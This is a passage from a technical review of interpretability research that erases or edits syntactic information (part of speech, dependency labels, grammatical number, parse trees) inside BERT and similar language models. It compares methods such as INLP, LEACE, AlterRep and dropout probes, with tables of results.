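Dobrzeniecka and colleagues replaced INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. One is mean projection, which comes from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). For a property with two values, it removes the direction that runs between the average vectors of the two classes. For properties with more values, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues computed one direction per class, running from the average of all other words to the average of that class.

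INLP's probe depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary between the classes, so it can miss how most words differ. In the noun and verb example, the average noun is (1, 2) and the average verb is (−1, −2). The direction between them is (1, 2), or about (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. Removing this direction gives the third column below.

| Word | Original vector | Mean projection | LEACE |
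|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Noun | (1, 4) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Verb | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Verb | (−1, −4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |

Nouns and verbs now occupy the same two points, and no classifier can distinguish them. Unlike INLP, mean projection needed only one step and preserved some of the differences between words.

The last column comes from *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), in which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average vector. A linear probe's average score for nouns equals its score for the average noun vector, so if nouns and verbs have the same average vector, the probe can't give one class a higher average score than the other. The result holds for the usual measures of error in training a probe,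 but a nonlinear probe may still do better than a constant answer.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. It computes

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*P* *W*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of all vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part related to the property, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from the original vector. In the example, this means subtracting (1, 2) from each noun and adding it to each verb. The average squared change is 5, compared with 8.2 for mean projection.

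For dependency labels, both methods removed 41 directions, while INLP had needed to remove more than 700. The table shows BERT-base's word-prediction accuracy in the experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. Without erasure, the accuracy was 94.1% for visible words and 57.0% for masked ones.

| Property and test | INLP | Its random control | Mean projection | Its random control | LEACE | Its random control |
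|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels, visible | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine tags, visible | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse tags, visible | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Dependency labels, masked | 17.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 56.7% | 48.2% | 56.5% |
| Fine tags, masked | 13.9% | 4.7% | 34.2% | 56.7% | 37.6% | 56.6% |
| Coarse tags, masked | 33.3% | 54.3% | 48.6% | 56.9% | 50.4% | 56.7% |

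The random controls now have almost no effect, so the losses must come from the particular directions removed. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy on visible words by 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 first reported. Predicting masked words is closer to BERT's pretraining task, and there the loss is 9 to 12 points, or between 15% and 22% of the words it had predicted correctly. Dependency labels, or something closely related to them, therefore affect BERT's predictions, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

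LEACE caused a smaller loss than mean projection in every row, although both removed the same number of directions. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, so the extra loss from mean projection probably reflects damage to other information. Mean projection can also go wrong when a few unusual vectors distort a class average. The LEACE figures are therefore the better estimates. They come from single runs, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results.

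The choice of method also affects which layers seem important. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT-base at a time. LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6, but INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. Probes recover these tags best from layers before layer 11, which is another sign that a property may be easiest to find in a layer where erasing it does little harm.

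Because LEACE does so little other damage, an experimenter can apply it to every layer at once, which prevents later layers from rebuilding the property. Belrose and colleagues used it this way to erase part-of-speech information from larger models that predict text from left to right. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. The error of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to do as well as that guessing, so even LEACE seems to disrupt more than its target when applied throughout a network.

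### Grammatical number

Agreement is a better test than general word prediction because the model can't reliably choose the verb form without information about whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues used INLP to erase number from BERT-base at either the subject or the masked verb, one layer at a time. They then tested the model on Wikipedia sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". The table shows the drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points.

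| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 29 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the masked verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

In these layers, INLP removed between 13 and 70 directions, and removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point. The information evidently moves from the subject to the verb, and Lasri and colleagues place this transfer between layers 3 and 8. After layer 8, a probe can still recover the subject's number from the subject's vector, but the model no longer depends on it there.

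BERT also represents the grammatical number of nouns and verbs along different directions. Erasing the directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject, and erasing those learned from nouns had no effect at the masked verb. This serves as a further control, since INLP produced both sets of directions in the same way, but erasing each set did harm only at the kind of word it was learned from. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together would hide the difference, because a single linear probe can classify both.

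The researchers blocked attention to the subject over ranges of layers to trace how information about it reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when only the masked verb was kept from attending to the subject, and by up to 40 when every word was. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. This may explain why erasing grammatical number at layer 8 had little effect at either the subject or the verb.

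Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found more evidence that BERT uses the number it encodes. They used INLP to find eight directions that represent the subject's number, then reversed each vector's components along those directions instead of erasing them. Erasing number should leave a model guessing between "is" and "are", while reversing it should make the model choose the wrong one. When they reversed the vectors of all words at layer 8, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. When they reversed only the subject's vector, it fell to 57.5%.

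Side effects can't easily explain such a consistent reversal. Hao and Linzen also altered the representations of words that have no grammatical number, and BERT was no worse at predicting those words. The same change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53.

Their results also show how an intervention can miss information that a model uses. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and changing its vector in the lower layers reversed the verb's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" shows it too, and changing "author" alone had no effect. Neither did changing both words. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the number over several positions when there are extra cues. But they learned their directions from subjects, and if BERT encodes number along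 different directions in verbs, as Lasri and colleagues found, the intervention may have missed the copy in "admires". Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a property.

### Removing correlated information

A random-direction control can't show whether erasure has also removed features correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe may use such features even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between classes will use any correlated feature that widens the gap for the hardest examples. INLP then removes part of that feature too.

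To show this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one MNLI sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. To give the classifier no reason to rely on them, they trained it only on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them. Erasing negation should therefore have made no difference, but when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Amnesic probing would have wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on negation.

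LEACE and mean projection avoid INLP's long series of projections, but they don't solve this problem. LEACE has to remove every linear relationship between the vectors and the label, whatever causes it. In the example with nouns and verbs, the second number might represent how common a word is. If nouns just happened to be more common in the sample, LEACE would still change that number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the relationship between the vectors and the labels of a chosen task.

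Many dependency labels nearly follow from the part of speech. The word "the" is almost always labeled as a determiner, and a comma as punctuation. Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on masked words by 8.8 points, and erasing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered it by 6.5, so much of the first drop could come from losing part-of-speech information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct dependency labels, accuracy on visible words rose to about 97%, above the original 94.1%, but those labels would also have restored most of the part-of-speech information. A more specific test would erase only the difference between nouns that are subjects and nouns that are objects.

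Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that these criticisms apply mainly to erasure, not to every intervention on a model's vectors. They tested interventions on BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number, using separately trained probes to check the altered vectors. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the targeted property, and selective if it leaves another property alone, in this case the number of a distractor noun. Erasure is complete when a probe gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability. If the probe gives them 70% and 30%, completeness is 0.6.

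No method did well on both measures in all layers. Methods that replaced the subject's number with the opposite one were far more reliable than methods that erased it, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. The two erasure methods were INLP and an older alternative to LEACE, so the comparison doesn't show how LEACE would have performed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes erasure from activation patching, in which an experimenter copies part of one input's vector into another input's vector. Erasure tests whether the model does worse without the information, while patching tests whether that information is enough to move the output in the expected direction.

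### Labels, trees and downstream tasks

A dependency label describes a word's relation to its head but doesn't identify the head. In "The doctor who paid the actor smiled", both "doctor" and "who" are subjects, and the labels alone don't show which verb each belongs to, so erasing labels tests only part of what a parse contains. The main results also concern the last layer, after which only the word-prediction step remains. BERT could have already used a whole tree in its middle layers.

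We would also expect grammatical information to matter most for word prediction. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) gives a mathematical argument that removing linguistic information makes a language model worse at predicting words if that information is strongly related to the text. Parts of speech meet this condition because they limit which words can fill a gap. The argument doesn't extend to a classifier that only has to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction".

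None of these experiments erased syntax from a model fine-tuned for inference or paraphrase detection. An experimenter could fine-tune BERT on MNLI plus Min and colleagues' examples of swapped subjects and objects, then erase the difference between subjects and objects from its representations. If the model relies on that difference, it should start to confuse "The doctor paid the actor" with "The actor paid the doctor", though its accuracy on most ordinary MNLI pairs might hardly change.

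## Replacing one parse with another inside the model

Erasure can show that a model uses grammatical information, but not that the model uses it as the grammar requires. A more specific test alters the model's internal vectors to encode a different parse of the same sentence, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Researchers call the altered vectors *counterfactual representations*. General damage to the vectors would rarely shift the answer consistently in the direction that fits the new parse.

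### Steering a sentence toward its other reading

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used sentences with two valid parses, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". If "and" joins two clauses, only the dog is tall and the missing verb is "was". If it joins two nouns, the man saw that both were tall, and the verb is "were". The words are the same in both cases, so the choice of verb depends only on the parse.

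The distances between words differ in the two trees. Some of these distances are listed below, based on a Universal Dependencies analysis in which "tall" is the head of its clause.

| Pair of words | Links apart with "was" | Links apart with "were" |
|---|---|---|
| girl, dog | 3 | 1 |
| girl, tall | 2 | 1 |
| dog, tall | 1 | 2 |
| saw, girl | 1 | 2 |

To push BERT toward the "were" reading, the researchers ran the sentence through the lower layers and collected its vectors. They then applied a probe that predicts tree distances and measured its error against the "were" tree. Gradient descent changes the vectors in small steps that reduce this error:

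*z*′ ← *z*′ − *η* ∇_(*z*′) *L*(*p*(*z*′), *s*′),

where *z*′ starts as the original vectors, *p* is the probe, *s*′ is the desired tree, *L* is the probe's error and *η* is the step size. The weights of BERT and the probe stay fixed. The procedure stops when 5,000 steps in a row bring no improvement. By then the probe should place "girl" about one link from "dog" instead of three. The upper layers process the altered vectors as usual, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the verbs.

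The researchers used Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes, plus nonlinear distance probes with two and three layers. They tested BERT-large on 243 sentences built from the "girl and dog" template. With the three-layer distance probe, the "were" tree significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers including 6 to 14. It raised that probability more than the "was" tree did at layers 4 to 21.

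A second set had 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet ran, and a pronoun such as "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. Here too the predictions moved toward the reading the researchers imposed, most clearly in the middle layers.

These results are good evidence that pretrained BERT uses something like tree distance, but they have weaknesses. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, and Agarwal and colleagues say the effects are not robust across models or probes. The 243 sentences combine only three choices for each of five words, so they provide much less independent evidence than 243 unrelated sentences would. The researchers also chose the candidate words for the "vet" sentences partly from what the model predicted with the altered vectors, which may have made the effect look larger. An edit toward the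 "were" tree could also change features that usually accompany joined nouns, such as plural number.

The researchers found no comparable effect in a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer should start with "The smart women" if the relative clause describes both groups, and with "rich men" if it describes only the men. The altered vectors encoded the intended trees, but the model's choice depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which parse they imposed. They took this as a sign that the model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

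### A probe that reads the wrong copy

In 2022, Tucker and colleagues proposed that the null result might have occurred because the probe read a copy of the parse that the model doesn't use.

Suppose a layer represents the parse with a number, 1 for "were" and −1 for "was", and stores it twice, as (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The upper layers use only the first number. An ordinary probe can predict the parse perfectly from the second, so training may give the probe weights of 0 and 1. Gradient descent then leaves the first number unchanged, because it doesn't affect the probe's output.

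| Probe | Weights | Vector before | Vector after | Verb before | Verb after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | were | were |
| Trained with dropout | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | were | was |

The second probe avoids the ordinary probe's mistake because a *dropout* layer sets a random part of its input to zero in each training step. A probe that relied on a single number would fail whenever that number was set to zero, so the probe tends to learn to use both copies. The experimenter switches dropout off before editing the vectors, and the edit changes both copies.

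To test whether BERT's vectors contain this kind of redundancy, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number vector from layer 4 in half. They trained a neural network to estimate how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The table gives the results in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
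| Fine-tuned for question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned for inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the two halves of the pretrained model's vectors shared no information, the whole would contain at least 2.2 + 2.6 = 4.8 nats. The estimate for the whole was only 2.7 nats, so the halves share at least 2.1 nats.

This doesn't show that BERT stores two complete parses. Both halves probably identify the word itself, which helps predict its depth because some words, such as "the", rarely sit near the top of a tree. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, almost any large part of a vector may also contain nearly all the information in the sentence. The figures also look rather high, since 2.7 nats would distinguish about 15 equally common depths. The test makes redundancy plausible, but evidence that the probe and the upper layers rely on different copies has to come from the interventions.

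### Dropout probes and question answering

Tucker and colleagues tested four versions of BERT-base: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on a later version of SQuAD, and two fine-tuned for natural language inference. They trained three-layer probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, five times each.

In pretrained BERT, edits made with depth probes had little or no effect without dropout but a clear effect at a dropout rate of 0.4. At least some of the earlier failure of depth probes therefore came from the probes and not from BERT. The change was larger still for the question-answering model, which was tested on three kinds of ambiguous sentence.

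| Sentence and question | What the parse decides | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" | Both groups, or only the women | 256 |
| "The women and the men who were desperate bribed the politician. Who was desperate?" | Both groups, or only the men | 192 |
| "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" | The girl or the boy | 256 |

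On the first template, switching the imposed parse at layer 2 changed the probability that the answer began with "the men" by at most 2 percentage points without dropout, and by about 20 points with a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller on the other two templates, but every positive dropout rate gave a larger average effect than no dropout.

This is the most direct evidence that a fine-tuned masked language model uses encoded syntax on a downstream task. The dropout probes' edits probably didn't work better just because they were larger. A dropout probe may need to change a vector more than an ordinary probe does, and larger changes normally have larger effects, but Tucker and colleagues measured the difference between two parses of the same sentence, and general damage should affect both versions in much the same way. The dropout probes also predicted trees less accurately than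 the ordinary ones, so greater accuracy can't explain the result either.

The contrast with the 2021 result is less clear because the earlier question-answering model was a large BERT, the test sentences were different, and the probes had less training. Even without dropout, distance probes had a small effect on the 2022 model, and this effect shrank when the researchers trained the probes for only 30 passes through the data instead of up to 100. Redundancy and weaker probes may each explain part of the original null result.

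### Supplying the correct parse

If the question-answering model uses the parse in its vectors, correcting a wrong parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this on 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but changing "was" to "were" makes it the keys. They edited the vectors at layer 4 to match the correct tree, without retraining the model.

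The edits usually improved the answers, and probes with more dropout usually helped more. The paper shows the gain over the unedited model only in a graph. It gives numbers for a small validation set, but none for the unedited model. On that set, edits at layer 4 gave an F1 of 71.9 to 73.4 with an ordinary distance probe and 74.2 to 75.8 with one that used a dropout rate of 0.2. Almost all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, so the set may have contained only 64 prompts, and a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

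The correct tree also contains most of the answer, because it specifies which noun the relative clause describes. The improvement shows that the upper layers can turn a correct attachment into a correct answer, but not that the model could have worked out the attachment by itself. In at least some of the sentences that the edit fixed, the original error probably came from the model's own parse rather than from a failure to use that parse for the task.

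### No effect on inference

The results were very different for inference. Tucker and colleagues fine-tuned one model on MNLI and another on MNLI plus HANS, the test set designed to expose shortcuts. They then used pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". The second sentence follows from the first only if "which are green" describes the keys.

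Both models answered "entailment" every time, whichever parse the researchers imposed on the first sentence. No edit changed a probability by more than one percentage point, even with dropout probes. This agrees with the evidence from HANS that inference models often rely on the words two sentences share. But if a model was already nearly certain, a small change in percentage points could be a considerable change in odds. For example, a fall in the probability of "entailment" from 99.9% to 99.0% makes the odds against it about ten times higher.

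The researchers also supplied the correct parse for 486 HANS pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The MNLI model's accuracy remained at 50% because it always predicted entailment. Its accuracy could have risen substantially, so this null result is informative, although the probe may have missed the representation the model uses.

The test could show almost nothing about the model trained on HANS, because its accuracy was already 99%. A better test would have imposed the wrong parse, with "actor" as the subject of "danced". If the model used the parse, it should then have accepted the false conclusion. Without that test, it remains unclear whether training on HANS taught the model to use syntax or only to recognise the templates.

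### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Changing a whole tree alters many relations at once. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed a single structural feature, whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause and should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should instead predict one that agrees with "officers".

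Their method, AlterRep, builds on the erasure method INLP. They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside it. The training sentences were all in the past tense, so that the verbs gave no information about number. To move a vector *h* inside the clause, they computed

*h*⁺ = *h*_N + *α* Σ_w |*λ*_w| *w*,

where each *w* is a direction pointing toward "inside", *λ*_w is how far *h* extends along it, and *h*_N is what remains of *h* without the eight directions. They set *α* to 4. A verb with a value of −0.5 along one direction would get a value of 2. Replacing the plus sign with a minus moves the vector outside the clause.

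Before any edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8%. Editing the layer 7 representation to place the masked verb inside the clause raised that probability by up to 14 percentage points. Placing the verb further outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, since it was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, however, the decrease reached 16 points.

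The controls make this result more convincing than its size alone would. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions didn't produce the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation is at least partly abstract.

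Probes could detect clause boundaries at every layer, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers, 5 to 8 in BERT-base. BERT may not use the boundary information in other layers, or the later layers may use it in a form that linear directions don't capture. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against reading too much into such negative results. Even at layer 7, the wrong verb's probability averaged only about 22% after the edit, so most of BERT's preference for the right verb remained.

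They also suggested applying the method to inference, by making the model represent the person acted upon as the one acting and then testing it on HANS. This would address the example of the doctor and the actor more directly than Tucker and colleagues' relative-clause templates do.

### Reversing the number of the subject

Hao and Linzen obtained a much larger effect on similar sentences when they reversed the subject's grammatical number. To do this, they computed

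*h*′ = *h* − *α* Σ_j *λ*_j *b*_j,

where the *b*_j are the directions that represent number and *λ*_j is how far *h* extends along each. Setting *α* to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 gives a mirror image. The effect was largest with *α* = 5, which turns each *λ* into −4*λ*. They found similar results in 25 other BERT models pretrained from different random weights.

Hao and Linzen's experiment also produced a false negative of the kind Tucker and colleagues had warned about. In layers 10 to 12, edits along directions learned from subjects had no effect, but when Hao and Linzen learned the directions from the position of the main verb, the same kind of edit reduced accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%. BERT still used the information, but they had trained the original probe on the wrong position.

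Reversing number has a larger effect than moving a clause boundary, but that doesn't make it better evidence of syntax. Number is largely a property of individual words, and the harder part of agreement is finding the noun that controls the verb. Reversing number shows that BERT uses the number value it has found, while moving a clause boundary is more informative about how it chooses the noun. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats these experiments as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features.

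### Vectors the model would not normally produce

An edit can give a network vectors that no real sentence would produce. The network's response may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input instead of how it processes language. This is a real concern for both linear methods above, because they reverse values and enlarge them fourfold. Tucker and colleagues suspected the same problem in their experiment, where the probes with the most dropout became less helpful after the longest edits.

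Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that even modest edits can move a model's vectors outside their natural range. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the circle, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common methods produced vectors outside the natural range in real networks.

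An unnatural vector does no harm if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix *W*, adding a change *v* for which *Wv* = 0 doesn't change the result. But an unnatural vector might activate a part of the network that normal sentences never use, and the model could then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

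A vector's distance from natural ones doesn't reliably identify these cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models hidden pathways that were inactive on all the normal test prompts. They looked for edits that had produced the expected answer only through these pathways. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural vector identified these edits less accurately than guessing, because they tended to be closer to natural vectors than the other edits were.

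Methods that search for edits by trying to produce a desired answer were especially likely to find the hidden pathways. The BERT experiments carry less of this risk because gradient descent computed their edits from the probes alone, without information about which verb or answer the researchers expected.

Probe-based edits can go wrong in other ways. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used nonlinear probes to edit variables that a model might compute while solving a task. The edits changed the model's answers but almost never to the correct alternative, even though the probes read the intended values from the edited vectors. Editing a variable that should have been irrelevant also changed the answers. The paper compares the edited vectors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. In discussing the method of Tucker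 and colleagues, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly argues that a more powerful edit may cause more unintended damage.

The best protection is to predict both what should change and what should stay the same. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with sentences in which clause boundaries shouldn't affect the verb, and Hao and Linzen did it by editing words that have no grammatical number. Tucker and colleagues predicted which way each change would go, but had no equivalent test with edits along random directions.

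### How reliable is replacing compared with erasing?

The table shows results by method from Canby and colleagues' comparison of replacing and erasing the subject's grammatical number in BERT. It gives each method's best results at the last layer, for edits at the masked verb. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (for the subject's number) and selectivity (for the distractor's), so a method scores well only if it does well on both.

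| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, so their results differ because AlterRep replaces the encoded property while INLP erases it. Canby and colleagues suggest that replacement works better because its result corresponds to a possible sentence. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives such a sentence, but English has no version of "boy" without number. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may therefore make arbitrary predictions from an erased vector. If so, the low completeness of erasure is partly due to the probe used to measure it.

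The gradient-based methods resemble the one that Tucker and colleagues used. They had low selectivity, so they also disturbed the distractor's number, which supports the worry about unintended damage. But they were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and two of them achieved the best balance of any method at layer 4, which happens to be where Tucker and colleagues supplied the correct parse. This is mildly reassuring, although a method that changes number cleanly may not change a whole tree as cleanly.

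BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time, but after AlterRep edited the representations at the last layer, it chose the wrong one almost every time. At that layer, the grammatical number encoded at the masked position is nearly the same thing as the answer, so the large effect confirms that the edit worked but reveals little about how BERT found the subject.

### Interventions on newer models

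Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies use interventions, and that research on syntax has moved from BERT-like models toward models that predict text from left to right. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied four left-to-right models. For each construction, they learned a single direction in the vectors and replaced a sentence's value along it with the value from a matching sentence, such as one with "men" instead of "man". Each inserted value came from a real sentence, but the resulting vector could still be unnatural.

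The experiments covered number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and sentences like "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw". Directions learned in one language also changed predictions in others, significantly more than in control tests. The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. This suggests that the models use fairly abstract grammatical features, but it doesn't show that BERT does.

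Redundancy also complicates interventions on attention. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is ___", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed. The experimenters forced four GPT-2 heads that normally link verbs to their subjects to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means the bed, the average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Besides redundancy, the paper suggests another explanation for the small drop, which is that these heads may have mattered more earlier in training.
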